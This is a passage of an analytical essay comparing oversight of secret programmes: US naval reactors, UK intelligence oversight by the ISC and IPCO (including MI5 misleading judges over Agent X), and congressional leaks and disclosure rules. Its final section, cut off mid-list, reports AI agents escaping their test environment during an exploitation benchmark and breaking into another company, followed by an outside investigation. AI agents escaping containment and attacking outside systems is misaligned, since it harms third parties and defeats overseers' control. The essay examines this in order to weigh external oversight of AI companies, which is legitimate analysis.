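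Rickover's own argument was that if you could not point to the person responsible when something went wrong, nobody had ever really been responsible. If an outside body has to approve a design, the engineers can start to treat its approval as proof that the design is safe. Without an outside licence to rely on, they have to satisfy themselves that it is safe.

These are real advantages, but they do not show that putting the regulator inside the organisation caused the good record. The Energy Department also regulates itself at its nuclear weapons sites, where the results were troubling enough for Congress to create the DNFSB. The Department of Energy's *Meeting Summary* (2003) records the Board's observation at that year's hearing that the department was owner, customer and regulator at once, and that these roles sometimes competed. In 1991 GAO concluded that radiation exposures at Naval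 Reactors' facilities were lower overall than at the department's other facilities. They were also lower than at commercial nuclear facilities, which do have an outside regulator. Something other than the regulator's position seems to explain much of the difference.

One possible explanation is that the technology changes slowly. Every ship in the fleet uses the same basic type of reactor, cooled by pressurised water. By 2003 the programme's reactors had run for a combined total of more than 5,400 years, and its designers avoided changes that had no clear benefit. Inspectors can therefore learn nearly everything that tends to go wrong with the reactors. Internal auditors at AI companies lack this advantage because the systems they examine change within months.

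The director personally interviews every officer who applies to operate the reactors, which means hundreds of candidates, according to *Statement of Admiral William Houston* (Houston, 2026). Headquarters engineers commit to five years, after which the programme offers the best of them the chance to stay, often for the rest of their careers. This produces great expertise, but it also means that most of the people checking the programme owe their careers to it.

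The programme's funding and contract terms also help. In 2003 the main contractors received their costs plus a fixed fee, with no bonuses, so they had little to gain by cutting corners to finish early. Few organisations working with dangerous technology can expect a customer as patient as the Navy. Houston, the current director, thanked Congress for its "historically strong support", but he also reported ageing buildings and about $7 billion in environmental liabilities, much of it for disused facilities that the programme still has to remove.

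### Outside checks

Naval Reactors receives some outside scrutiny. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian power stations, has reviewed some naval reactor designs but does not license them. The Navy also encourages states to monitor radiation around its bases themselves, and Mueller and colleagues report that the states' findings have matched the Navy's.

GAO's review in the early 1990s was the most thorough. Its staff spent 14 months reviewing the programme's laboratories and other Energy Department sites, with unrestricted access to people, buildings and records. They examined 919 audits that field offices had carried out over three years, and found that nearly all the problems recorded in them were minor. GAO told Congress it had found "no significant deficiencies". This is much stronger evidence than the programme's own reports, because GAO did not depend on Naval Reactors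 for its budget or its staff's careers.

But the main outside studies that the programme's 2026 reports cite are old. They are GAO's from 1991, a 1983 evaluation of one shipyard by federal health researchers, and harbour surveys by the Environmental Protection Agency, the latest from 2005. More recent praise does not always rest on independent checking. In a September 2003 letter, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board told the director that the programme's reports "clearly demonstrate" the programme's commitment to protecting the public. The Board was relying on reports that Naval Reactors had sent it and on the NASA study.

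Congress could ask GAO to repeat its review every few years. GAO has already shown that cleared outsiders can examine the programme without taking over its regulation. The director would keep his power to make decisions and stop dangerous work.

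## The United Kingdom: a parliamentary committee and a judicial commissioner

Britain has three main intelligence agencies: MI5, which works mostly at home; the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), which spies abroad; and GCHQ, which intercepts communications. The nine politicians on the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) examine the agencies' policies, spending and some past operations. The judges and inspectors of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) check whether particular acts of surveillance are lawful. A minister can withhold information from the politicians but not from the judges. Even so, MI5 has twice given the judges a false impression of what it was doing.

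### What ministers can keep from the committee

Under the UK Parliament's *Justice and Security Act 2013*, the Prime Minister nominates each candidate for the ISC after consulting the Leader of the Opposition, and can therefore keep a likely critic off the committee. The House of Commons or the House of Lords then makes the appointment. Ministers cannot serve. Members choose their own chair and normally stay until the next general election unless their own house votes to remove them. The Prime Minister cannot dismiss a member who becomes a critic.

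When the committee asks an agency for information, the agency's head must either "arrange for it to be made available" or tell the committee that it cannot have it "because the Secretary of State has decided that it should not be disclosed". Before 2013 the agency heads could refuse on their own authority. A minister now has to take responsibility, and can refuse on either of two grounds:

- **National security.** The information must be "sensitive", and the minister must also consider that national security requires withholding it from the committee. Sensitive information covers the agencies' sources and methods, particular operations, and anything from a foreign government that has not agreed to share it.
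- **Ordinary parliamentary practice.** The minister would think it proper to refuse the same information to a normal Commons committee, for reasons that go beyond national security.

Nearly everything an intelligence agency does involves a source, a method or an operation, so the definition of "sensitive" excludes very little. The main limit on the first ground is the minister's own view of what national security requires.

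The rules on particular operations are tighter. The committee may examine an operation only if the Prime Minister agrees that it is over and of significant national interest, if the Prime Minister asks the committee to examine it, or if the government volunteers information. In the last case, the committee has no right to demand more than the government provides.

The committee must also send each report to the Prime Minister before publishing it. After consulting the committee, he can remove anything he considers harmful to the agencies' work. The committee must disclose any removal in the published version, and it can put the removed material in a secret report to him. The Act sets no deadline for his review.

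### Judges who approve surveillance in advance

Suppose MI5 wants to read a suspect's messages. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, it needs a warrant, which normally takes effect only after two people have agreed to it:

1. MI5 applies to the Home Secretary, who decides whether the surveillance is necessary and proportionate.
2. A Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, reviews the Home Secretary's decision. MI5 cannot start until the judge approves.
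3. If the judge refuses, she must give written reasons. The Home Secretary can then ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the judge who leads IPCO, to decide the matter.
4. In an urgent case MI5 can start at once, but a judge must review the warrant within three working days. If she refuses to approve it, the surveillance has to stop.

The judge applies the principles that courts use to review government decisions, so she asks whether the Home Secretary was entitled to approve the warrant, not whether she would have approved it herself. Critics considered this test too deferential. Still, a British judge can stop an interception before it begins, while American congressional committees receive notice of a covert action but cannot veto it.

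When a judge must approve a warrant before it is used, MI5 also holds up its own work if it is slow to answer the judge's questions. By contrast, the US Energy Department could keep the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board waiting for months while the department's own work carried on.

IPCO relies on inspections for work that has already begun. Under section 235 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, anyone who holds or has held a post in a public authority, including individual intelligence officers, must give the judges "all such documents and information as the Commissioner may require". They must also help with inspections, for example by giving access to computer systems. Public authorities must report certain errors as soon as they know of them. The section contains no ministerial veto and no exception for sensitive information, but it sets no penalty for disobedience.

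Some intrusive work does not need a judge's approval in advance. MI5 authorises its own use of informants, whom British law calls covert human intelligence sources, and IPCO inspects a selection of cases afterwards.

| Question | ISC | IPCO |
|---|---|---|
| Must the overseer be told, or must it ask? | It must ask | Agencies must apply for warrants and report errors; inspectors ask for the rest |
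| Who decides what is relevant? | The committee chooses its subjects, but needs the Prime Minister's agreement for most operations | The commissioners |
| Who controls who is cleared? | The Prime Minister nominates members; the Cabinet Office controls staffing | The Prime Minister appoints judges whom senior judges recommend; the Home Office provides staff |
| What follows a refusal? | The committee can complain to Parliament | A judge can refuse a warrant; for inspections, the Act sets no penalty |
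| Whom may the overseer tell? | Parliament, after the Prime Minister's cuts | The Prime Minister, who publishes an annual report with any cuts, and the tribunal that hears complaints about the agencies |

### The detainee inquiry and the Russia report

In December 2013 the government asked the ISC to take over an inquiry into whether British intelligence officers had been complicit in the mistreatment of prisoners after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The committee read about 40,000 documents and took 50 hours of evidence. It then asked to question officers who had dealt with the prisoners or handled their cases. Theresa May, the Prime Minister, would not allow this on terms the committee could accept, so in June 2018 the committee ended the inquiry and published its findings to that point.

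The government relied broadly on the convention that ministers and senior officials answer to Parliament, and junior staff do not. It could also fairly point to the volume of documents it had handed over. The Act gives the government's position some support, because the committee's right of access covers "information" and does not include a power to summon a particular witness.

Even so, the committee found 232 cases in the documents where British officers had supplied questions or intelligence to foreign services after they knew or suspected mistreatment. In 28 more, officers had suggested, planned or agreed to operations to move prisoners between countries without legal process. But files rarely record why an officer kept sending questions, or who told him he could. The committee believed it could not give a credible account of who was responsible without those witnesses. In 2019 the government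 replaced its guidance on detainees but declined to set up a judge-led inquiry.

The delay in publishing the committee's report on Russian activity in Britain showed that the Prime Minister had no deadline for his review. The committee sent Boris Johnson the finished report on 17 October 2019. Dominic Grieve, the committee's chairman, said that the agencies had already cleared it and that a Prime Minister normally replied within ten days. Johnson's office said the average was about six weeks. Parliament dissolved for a general election on 6 November with the report unpublished, and Johnson cleared it the day after he won.

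By then the committee no longer existed, because its members' terms had ended with the old Parliament. Johnson had to nominate members for a new one, which did not meet until July 2020. Its members chose Julian Lewis as chairman over the government's preferred candidate, Chris Grayling, and published the report within a week. Johnson's review had taken about eight weeks, not much longer than the average his office had quoted, but publication took another seven months. Fixed deadlines for the review and for nominating members after an election would remove both opportunities for delay.

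### The dispute over staff and remit

The ISC's staff depend on the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and does intelligence work within the committee's remit. The government agreed in 2013 that the staff should move out of the department and that safeguards would protect them until they did. In the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Press Notice* (2025) of 1 May, its chairman, Lord Beamish, wrote that these safeguards had been "comprehensively dismantled". The Record's *British intelligence facing ‘oversight crisis’ from government interference* called the notice a rare public letter.

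The dispute is partly about money. According to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *ISC Annual Report 2023–2025 Press Notice* (2025), the committee's office has had 15.1 full-time posts and a budget of £1.84 million since the 2013 Act, while the agencies have grown enormously. The budget is so small that cost can hardly explain the refusal to increase it. The committee has not published evidence that officials used their control to stop a particular inquiry, but staff who want a career in the Cabinet Office have a reason not to annoy it, even if no one there applies pressure.

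Ministers have mostly answered in general terms. In *Intelligence and Security Committee*, a written reply to a question about staffing, Oppong-Asare (2025) promised only to keep "engaging constructively". By December the committee was encouraged that ministers recognised the importance of its independence and were looking for a solution. Lewis, by then a former chairman, raised the Cabinet Office's "dominant role" again in the Commons in February 2026 (Lewis, 2026, *Cabinet Office*).

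The committee also wants a wider remit. The Act names the three agencies, and a memorandum agreed with the Prime Minister lists the other intelligence work the committee may examine. Ministers told Parliament in 2013 that the committee would oversee substantially all of the government's intelligence and security work. Since then, some of this work, including the screening of foreign investments for security risks, has moved to ordinary departments, and the government has been slow to update the list.

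In April 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the committee had received independent staff and how far the revision of the memorandum had progressed. Jarvis (2026) replied in *Intelligence and Security Committee* that officials engaged "routinely and constructively" with the committee. Meanwhile, the government plans separate oversight for one secret field. In June the Defence Nuclear Enterprise (2026), which runs Britain's nuclear submarine and warhead programmes, announced plans for a new Commons committee to examine its spending.

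Parliament can strengthen the ISC without changing the Act. On 4 February 2026 the Commons demanded the government's papers on Peter Mandelson, the former ambassador to Washington, and gave the committee a role in deciding what to black out on security grounds. On 5 March the committee considered one proposed deletion and directed the government to make it, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Press Notice* (2026). In November Little (2026), the Cabinet Office's Permanent Secretary, wrote to Beamish that more documents might need the same treatment. The committee rules on the government's proposed cuts to these papers, even though the Prime Minister decides what it may publish in its own reports.

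### The Afghan data breach

In February 2022 a defence official accidentally sent a spreadsheet with details of nearly 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, many of them because they had worked with British forces. The Ministry of Defence discovered the leak in August 2023, when someone posted part of the list on Facebook. The following month a court granted an injunction that barred anyone from reporting the leak or the injunction itself. Ministers then began secretly bringing some of the people on the list to Britain. The ISC learned of all this when a judge lifted the injunction in July 2025.

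The government had a serious reason for secrecy, because the Taliban might not have known about the list and could have used it to find and kill people. But several journalists bound by the injunction had already discovered the breach, and in December 2023 ministers briefed John Healey, then the opposition's defence spokesman. It is hard to see why telling nine politicians who routinely read top-secret papers would have been a greater risk.

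The subject was clearly relevant to the committee, because the list also identified MI6 officers and defence intelligence had produced the government's assessments of the danger. Beamish protested that a high classification is not a lawful reason for keeping material from the committee. He was right, and the Act does not mention injunctions either. But nobody had formally refused the committee anything. The committee had a right to request information, but officials had no duty to volunteer it, and the committee could not ask about a breach that a court had forbidden anyone to mention. American law would at least have required officials to report a significant intelligence failure.

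The committee opened its own inquiry that month. In August 2026 the Commons Defence Committee concluded that "prolonged secrecy" and "inadequate challenge" had helped turn the breach into "a wider failure of governance", according to Civil Service World's *MoD Afghan data breach was a 'foreseeable systemic failure', MPs find* (2026). The ISC could have provided some of that challenge in private while the injunction was in force.

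### MI5's stored data

IPCO's first serious test concerned how MI5 handled information after collecting it. Before approving a warrant, judges must be satisfied that the agency has proper arrangements for storing, copying and deleting the material. MI5 assured them that it had such arrangements. In February 2019, MI5 told IPCO that it could not be sure who had access to the data on one of its computer systems, how many copies existed or whether staff were deleting it on time.

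Sajid Javid, the Home Secretary, told Parliament about the problem in vague terms that May and said that MI5 was already taking steps to fix it. Documents that emerged in a lawsuit by the campaign group Liberty showed that Lord Justice Fulford, then the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, had written that MI5's past handling of the data was "undoubtedly unlawful". He could not reconcile what MI5 had told his judges with what it had known for years.

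Fulford had a remedy that most overseers lack, because MI5 needed his office to approve its next warrants. He sent in inspectors, put the agency under what he called "special measures", and agreed that warrants could continue only after MI5 had introduced new safeguards.

The judges' approval was much less useful before MI5 admitted the problem, because for more than a year they had approved warrants based on a false description. A judge can test the reasoning in an application, but somebody has to inspect the computer system to check the facts. In January 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the agencies, ruled that MI5 had held data unlawfully since late 2014 and that the Home Office had failed to make adequate inquiries from 2016. The tribunal did not cancel the warrants or order MI5 to destroy the data.

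### Agent X

In the second case IPCO's inspectors did look, and they found the truth. MI5 then talked IPCO out of it.

The case concerned a right-wing extremist whom the courts call Agent X. He was an MI5 informant who abused two partners and used his connection with MI5 to terrorise one of them, known as Beth. MI5's policy is neither to confirm nor to deny that anyone is an informant. But when the BBC reporter Daniel De Simone was preparing a story about X, an MI5 officer told him that X was an informant. The Attorney General later went to court to stop the BBC from identifying X, and an MI5 witness testified that the agency had kept to its policy.

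IPCO (2025) set out its own part in these events in an unusually frank statement:

1. In August 2022 inspectors examined the case in detail. They found poor record-keeping and failures to protect people whom X might harm. They also concluded from MI5's files that somebody had told the BBC about X.
2. In February 2023 IPCO sent MI5 a draft report so that it could check the facts. MI5 "robustly asserted" that the inspectors were wrong about the BBC.
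3. IPCO asked in April for records from the time that supported this. In December Sir Brian Leveson, who had succeeded Fulford, asked again in writing. MI5 had no such records, but gave him firm assurances and copies of its evidence to the High Court.
4. IPCO deleted the finding and sent MI5 the final report in March 2024.

Leveson's inspectors had been right two and a half years before MI5 accepted, in January 2025, that its evidence was false. MI5 accepted this after the BBC had challenged the evidence.

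De Simone argues in *MI5 misled watchdog about neo-Nazi spy case* that IPCO deleted a correct finding and added three new falsehoods to its final report. One, he writes, was that his own witness statement had confirmed that no disclosure took place. IPCO says that he "did not assert" a disclosure in his statement. That is different from confirming that there was none, and an inspector who mistakes silence for confirmation has made an error for which MI5 is not solely to blame.

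IPCO has a partial defence. MI5 should have kept a clear record of its decision whether or not it had told the BBC, and the final report criticised it for not doing so. The inspectors also had some reason to trust testimony prepared for the High Court, since a witness who knowingly makes a false statement there can go to prison. But the testimony and the assurances both came from MI5, so neither could confirm the other. The records were supposed to support MI5's account, so their absence should have counted against MI5.

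A strong right of access is still very valuable in a case like this, because without the files the inspectors would have had only MI5's word from the start. They lost that benefit at the fact-checking stage, when IPCO gave an unsupported assurance more weight than its own reading of the documents. IPCO could have kept the finding and printed MI5's denial beside it. It could also have used section 235 to demand an explanation from the officer who had spoken to De Simone. He might have lied, but he would have had to personally lie to a judge instead of leaving colleagues to repeat a story he knew was false.

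### The later inquiries and rulings

On 2 July 2025 the High Court ruled that MI5 had misled two courts, Leveson, and the security-cleared lawyers who represent people shut out of secret hearings. The judges said that these safeguards work properly only if the agencies keep to "high standards of candour", in a passage quoted in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Beth v Security Service* (2025). They found serious flaws in the investigations that followed MI5's admission and called for a new independent investigation under Leveson.

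Leveson was a convenient choice because he and his staff already had access to MI5's secrets, but choosing him meant that an overseer was leading an inquiry into how MI5 had deceived him. His deputy, Sir John Goldring, carried out the investigation. Leveson also lacked the authority to begin it on his own. Section 235 lets commissioners demand anything they need for their functions, but those functions did not include investigating what MI5 had told the courts. In IPCO's *Investigation into the provision of false evidence to the High Court*, a progress letter to the Attorney General, he explained that it had been "necessary to extend my statutory powers". The Prime Minister extended them that September, about ten weeks after the court's ruling.

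Even this inquiry had trouble getting a complete file. Leveson was satisfied with MI5's cooperation, but wrote in December 2025 that it was "surprising" that relevant material was still turning up more than three years after his inspectors had first examined the case (IPCO's *Agent X Progress update*). Since he did not accuse MI5 of obstruction, a likely explanation is poor record-keeping, which can keep material from an inspector almost as effectively as a refusal to hand it over.

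Goldring's report came out on 16 July 2026. According to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026), he found "serious and systemic failures". The officer who spoke to De Simone had known all along what he had done but did not report it, and others in MI5 also knew. Lawyers never explained the duty to be candid because they assumed that everyone who contributed to the agency's witness statements understood it. MI5 had also given IPCO its second assurance without making further checks, which it certainly should have made.

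Lawless (2026) reported in *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* that Shabana Mahmood, the Home Secretary, had promised "urgent action" to strengthen oversight of MI5. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, accepted the findings and has begun reforms, which IPCO will monitor. Earlier in 2026 MI5 had apologised to Beth and paid her compensation.

On 3 November 2026 the High Court decided not to start contempt proceedings against MI5, McCallum or any individual officer, ruling that it "would not be in the public interest" (The Straits Times' *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence* (2026)). In *Spies and judges*, Green criticised the court for declining to hold the agency to account. The ruling does little to discourage the next officer from staying silent while a false account reaches a judge. The police can still pass the matter to prosecutors if they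 think they have enough evidence of an offence such as perverting the course of justice.

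## What a cleared overseer may tell others

Officials who deny an overseer access often say she might leak secrets. The first premise of the argument from precedent is that a few cleared people can see a programme's secrets without the secrets getting out. American experience mostly supports this, but the evidence is thin. The opposite danger is that an overseer finds something wrong and cannot tell anyone with the power to stop it.

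### Leaks from Congress

James Wolfe was the Senate intelligence committee's director of security for more than 28 years and was responsible for the secrets the executive branch sent it. In 2017, when the FBI was investigating how classified information had got into a news article, he lied to its agents about his dealings with reporters, including one who had helped write the article. He pleaded guilty to making a false statement and was sentenced in December 2018 to two months in prison. According to the Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Senate Employee Sentenced to Prison Term on False Statements Charge*, the information he admitted passing on was unclassified and concerned a witness the committee had subpoenaed. He had betrayed the committee's trust, but prosecutors never proved that he disclosed classified information.

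Some earlier leaks are equally hard to trace. In the mid-1970s, so much from a House inquiry into the intelligence agencies reached the press that a Republican member demanded action from the chairman, Otis Pike. According to Time, Pike replied, "I do not know where the leaks have come from." A decade later, Time reported that several versions of the Senate committee's report on the Iran-Contra affair were circulating before the committee had finished it. Senator Patrick Leahy later admitted letting a reporter read an unclassified draft and gave up his seat on the committee over it.

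Other members have disclosed secrets openly because they objected to what the CIA was doing. In 1988 Jim Wright, the Speaker of the House, told reporters that CIA officials had testified to provoking unrest in Nicaragua. In 1995 Robert Torricelli, a member of the House intelligence committee, revealed that a Guatemalan colonel linked to two killings had been a paid CIA informant. The CIA regarded both disclosures as leaks like any other, though Torricelli's led to public scrutiny of the kind of people the agency was paying.

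### Leaks from the executive branch

The executive branch leaks too, and probably much more. In April 1986 David Durenberger, the Republican chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, held officials in his own party's administration largely responsible for disclosures of secrets (Engelberg, 1986, *Senator Attacks Secrecy Breaches*). Republican staff on another Senate committee reviewed the leaks of early 2017 and found that news articles had cited "virtually every possible permutation of anonymous current and former U.S. officials" (The Washington Times, 2017).

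The criminal cases of 2026 also involve the executive branch and its contractors. The Associated Press's *Ex-Trump national security adviser Bolton gets 6 months in prison* (2026) reported in December that John Bolton had sent classified information to relatives. Prosecutors have charged two contractors with leaking to journalists. One case concerns material on Venezuela (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Contractor in classified-documents leak case indicted on six counts*, 2026). The other concerns intelligence reports that the contractor allegedly opened outside his work duties (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist*, 2026).

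Presidents still tend to blame Congress for leaks, as the Trump administration did to explain why it had not told members about the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. But several news organisations had learned of the raid in advance, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio thanked them for holding back the story (Bauder 2026, *Trump administration thanks the media for keeping quiet before the strike*). Those leaks almost certainly came from the administration's own side.

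### Why nobody can compare the two

When an agency thinks someone has leaked classified information, it can send the Justice Department a "crimes report". The Federation of American Scientists obtained the yearly totals for 2009 to 2015, which ranged from 18 to 55. The total rose to 120 in 2017, according to POGO's *CIA Drove Spike in Media Leak Investigation Requests Under Trump*, and had fallen to 55 by 2020.

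These figures measure how often agencies report leaks. The CIA sent 75 of the 2017 reports, and most of those concerned leaks from before Trump took office. The reports also identify the agency whose information got out, which may not be where the leaker worked. The CIA accounted for more than 64% of the reports, but a former CIA official told POGO's reporters that his colleagues mostly blamed the House intelligence committee. They had only a suspicion, and the committee oversees their agency.

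The Justice Department told Congress in 2010 that most reports of leaks contained too little information to start an investigation, typically because the agency had not identified everyone with access to the leaked material. The FBI found a suspect in about half of the cases it opened, but even then prosecution was "extremely rare".

Even with better records, the two groups would be hard to compare because they differ so much in size. In the 1980s the intelligence committees had 31 members and more than 60 staff who heard about planned covert operations, according to *Congress Is Crippling the CIA*. Around the same time, 125,000 to 185,000 people had clearances for the most sensitive intelligence (*US Leak-Plugging Effort Turns Inward*). The committees could therefore have leaked far more per person and still caused only a small share of all leaks. But comparing a committee member with an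 average cleared technician would be unfair, because the member hears about many programmes and talks to reporters every week.

The most thorough recent search for leakers in Congress ended with nobody charged with leaking. In leak investigations opened in 2017, the Justice Department sought the phone and email records (mostly not the contents) of two members of Congress and 43 people who had been congressional staff. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Department of Justice’s Issuance of Compulsory Process* (2024) found that prosecutors had picked most of the staff because those staff had seen the information shortly before the press published it. Some of the 45 may still have leaked, since leakers are hard to catch. The inspector general warned that such searches could discourage oversight, because staff had become suspects "for nothing more than performing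 constitutionally authorized oversight", as MPR News' *Trump-era Justice Department subpoenaed congressional staffers, watchdog finds* (2024) quotes the report.

Officials have also used the suspicious timing of a leak as a reason to tell Congress less. In 2025 an assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency leaked soon after officials had posted it on a system Congress uses, and the Trump administration moved to restrict what it shared. According to Tully Legal, Jim Himes called the leak unacceptable but said the suspicion of Congress was "unsubstantiated speculation". President George W. Bush had tried something similar in October 2001, when he limited sensitive briefings to eight congressional leaders. He suspended the order after five days of protest from both parties (Congressional Research Service, *Informing Congress*).

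The first premise therefore holds in a modest form. Overseers sometimes leak, but there is no good evidence that they leak more than the people who run the programmes, and there are far fewer overseers.

### How the Senate can publish a secret

Every member of the House swears not to disclose classified information except as the House or its rules allow. Senators take no such oath, the Congressional Research Service notes, although their staff must sign nondisclosure agreements. But section 8 of Senate Resolution 400, which created the Senate intelligence committee in 1976, sets out how the Senate can release a secret even if the President objects. Point of Order's *A Closer Look at the Senate’s Procedures for Releasing Classified Information* (2014) describes the steps:

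1. The committee votes that disclosure would serve the public interest.
2. If the information came from the executive branch, which wants it kept secret, the committee consults the Senate's majority and minority leaders and then notifies the President.
3. The President has five days to object. He must do so personally and in writing, and certify that the threat to the national interest outweighs any public interest in disclosure. If he does not object, the committee may publish.
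4. If he does object, the committee or the two leaders acting together may refer the matter to the full Senate.
5. The Senate meets in closed session on the fourth day after the referral and must vote by the end of the ninth. It can approve the release, forbid it or leave the decision to the committee.

The House has a similar rule, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025).

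Anchorage Daily News (2013) reported that the Senate committee had never used section 8 in nearly 40 years. Critics took this to mean that Congress was unwilling to question the agencies' claims about secrecy. A kinder explanation is that the senators who wrote the rule expected the committee and the President to settle most disagreements, and the procedure gives them several chances to do so. The committee negotiated with the executive branch over what to black out even for its study of CIA interrogations.

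A threat to publish gives the committee some bargaining power, but less with every decade it goes unused. The bigger obstacle to publishing is that section 8 requires a majority vote. The members most worried about a programme are often a minority on the committee, and they cannot explain their case to voters or to most of their colleagues before the vote.

The House committee did use its version in 2018, when its Republican majority voted to release a memo accusing the FBI of misusing its surveillance powers against a former Trump campaign adviser. President Trump, who wanted the memo published, declassified it. He at first refused to release the Democrats' reply, which came out two weeks later with parts blacked out. The procedure worked quickly for a majority that agreed with the President, but overseers need it most when they disagree with him.

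A single member of Congress also cannot easily challenge a classification decision. Government employees can file a formal challenge and appeal the result to a panel. But when Senator Chris Murphy contested the secrecy of a report on the killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, the panel said it would not hear an appeal from him or any other member of Congress, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Senator’s Challenge to War Powers Secrecy Blocked*.

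### Speaking on the Senate floor

A member of Congress acting alone can reveal a secret in a speech. Under the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, members "shall not be questioned in any other Place" about what they say in either house, so prosecutors could not charge a senator for reading a classified document aloud in the chamber. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing and put much of the rest into its record. The Supreme Court ruled the next year that the clause protected what he and his aide did at the hearing, but not his arrangement with a private publisher.

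The Speech or Debate Clause does not protect a senator who reveals a secret in a speech from discipline by other members of Congress. The Senate's rules direct its ethics committee to investigate any unauthorised disclosure of the intelligence committee's information, and two thirds of the Senate can expel a member. She would also probably lose her seat on the intelligence committee and hear no more secrets, so she would have to be very sure that revealing this one was worth losing access to all later ones. She might also misjudge the harm, and the clause would protect her from prosecution even if the speech got somebody killed.

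Congressional staff have much less freedom to speak than members of Congress do. The Speech or Debate Clause can cover an aide who helps with legislative work, but not one who calls a reporter, and it does not protect inspectors general or the engineers of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB).

### The warnings of Wyden and Udall

In May 2011 the Senate was about to extend parts of the Patriot Act, a counterterrorism law passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. One part, section 215, let the FBI obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The government had secretly persuaded the surveillance court that section 215 covered the records of nearly every phone call in the United States, arguing that the NSA needed all of them to find the few that mattered.

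Ron Wyden, a Democratic member of the Senate intelligence committee, knew how the government had interpreted the Patriot Act but could not disclose it. He told the Senate that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" when they found out. "It's almost as if there are two Patriot Acts," he said, adding that many members of Congress "haven't even read the one that matters" (Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *In Speech, Wyden Says Official Interpretations of Patriot Act Must be Made* (2011)).

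Wyden and Mark Udall, another Democrat on the committee, proposed requiring the Attorney General to publish the government's reading of the law without describing any particular programme. The Senate never voted on the proposal, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2011). Wyden settled for a promise of a committee hearing, and Congress extended the law for four years. That September the two senators warned the Attorney General in a letter that Americans would "eventually and inevitably" discover the gap between the public and secret versions of the law (quoted in Techdirt's *Senators Wyden & Udall To DOJ*, 2011).

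At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data at all on millions of Americans. "No, sir," Clapper answered, adding "not wittingly". Wyden knew the answer was false, but correcting it would have revealed the NSA's secret bulk collection of phone records. In June Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked a court order that proved Clapper's answer false. Congress ended the bulk collection two years later.

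Wyden argued that agencies may keep their methods secret but not the law. That principle is good but hard to apply here, because anyone who read that section 215 covered everybody's phone records would have guessed what the NSA was doing with them. Officials therefore had a real reason to resist publication. Still, Congress debated the programme openly after 2013 and kept a narrower version, which suggests that it could have had the same debate in 2011.

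The senators could have asked the committee to use section 8, as the Anchorage Daily News pointed out, but its chair, Dianne Feinstein, supported the programme, and they would almost certainly have lost. Either senator could also have described the programme on the Senate floor. Instead, they obeyed the rules and gave warnings too vague to change many votes. The warnings were right, but the public did not listen until a contractor broke the law.

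### When an overseer stops publishing

An overseer that normally publishes its findings can also stop doing so. For years the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) posted its inspectors' weekly and monthly reports from nuclear weapons sites, which gave journalists and local residents a regular account of safety problems. In the summer of 2026 it stopped posting them while it worked with the Energy Department on a "document sensitivity review process", according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*.

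Such a review can be reasonable, because a spy might learn something from years of unclassified reports that no single report reveals. But the reports are about the department, so it avoids bad publicity for as long as the review lasts. The Board announced the pause next to a link to its July complaint about access. The public could therefore read that the department was withholding information from the inspectors, but not what the inspectors had managed to see, which is a serious loss for a body that can only advise.

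### Whether a briefing makes overseers share the blame

If an overseer knows about a secret programme and says nothing, officials can respond to its exposure in the press by saying that Congress knew. The Justice Department made this argument to Wyden and Udall before the press exposed the classified uses of section 215. According to KPCW, the department told them in an October 2011 letter that Congress had known about those uses in detail and had still renewed the section. The White House had similarly used briefings to claim that congressional leaders had approved of the warrantless surveillance programme.

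Overseers who accept secret briefings can at least object in private, and quiet pressure sometimes works, so cynics go too far when they conclude that overseers would do better to refuse. For example, the NSA used to collect records of Americans' emails in bulk. Senators Wyden and Udall said in 2013 that they had spent much of 2011 pressing officials for evidence that this was useful, that the officials could not provide it, and that the government then shut the programme down. An intelligence spokesman attributed the closure to "operational and resource reasons", which is compatible with the senators' account, since a programme is easy to cut when nobody can show that it is useful.

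An overseer's share of the blame should depend on what she could have done. The members who voted to renew section 215 after reading the secret interpretation share responsibility for it. Those who could have read it but did not bother also share some responsibility. Rockefeller, who could not consult a lawyer and wrote to object on the day of his briefing, deserves much less blame.

The public usually cannot tell which briefed members objected to a programme and which did not. The attendance record that Congress has required since 2010 does not have to show who objected. Congress could let any briefed member file a written dissent, which would stay secret until officials declassified the programme and would then have to be released. Officials could no longer count a member's silence as consent.

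## Outside investigators' access to AI companies, judged by the same questions

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate. The agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, had got out of their test environment while taking ExploitGym, a test that measures how well they can exploit flaws in software. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible.

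METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the best-documented case of outsiders examining an AI company's secrets, because METR described in detail its terms of access and the weaknesses of its evidence.

### Six days on OpenAI's premises

Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, visited OpenAI with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was working for METR under contract. They planned to stay for two days from the evening of 29 July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, and they spent six days there in total. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the evidence.

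OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. Within those dates, the two sides agreed on seven questions:

- Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend to release them?
- What instructions had the agents received?
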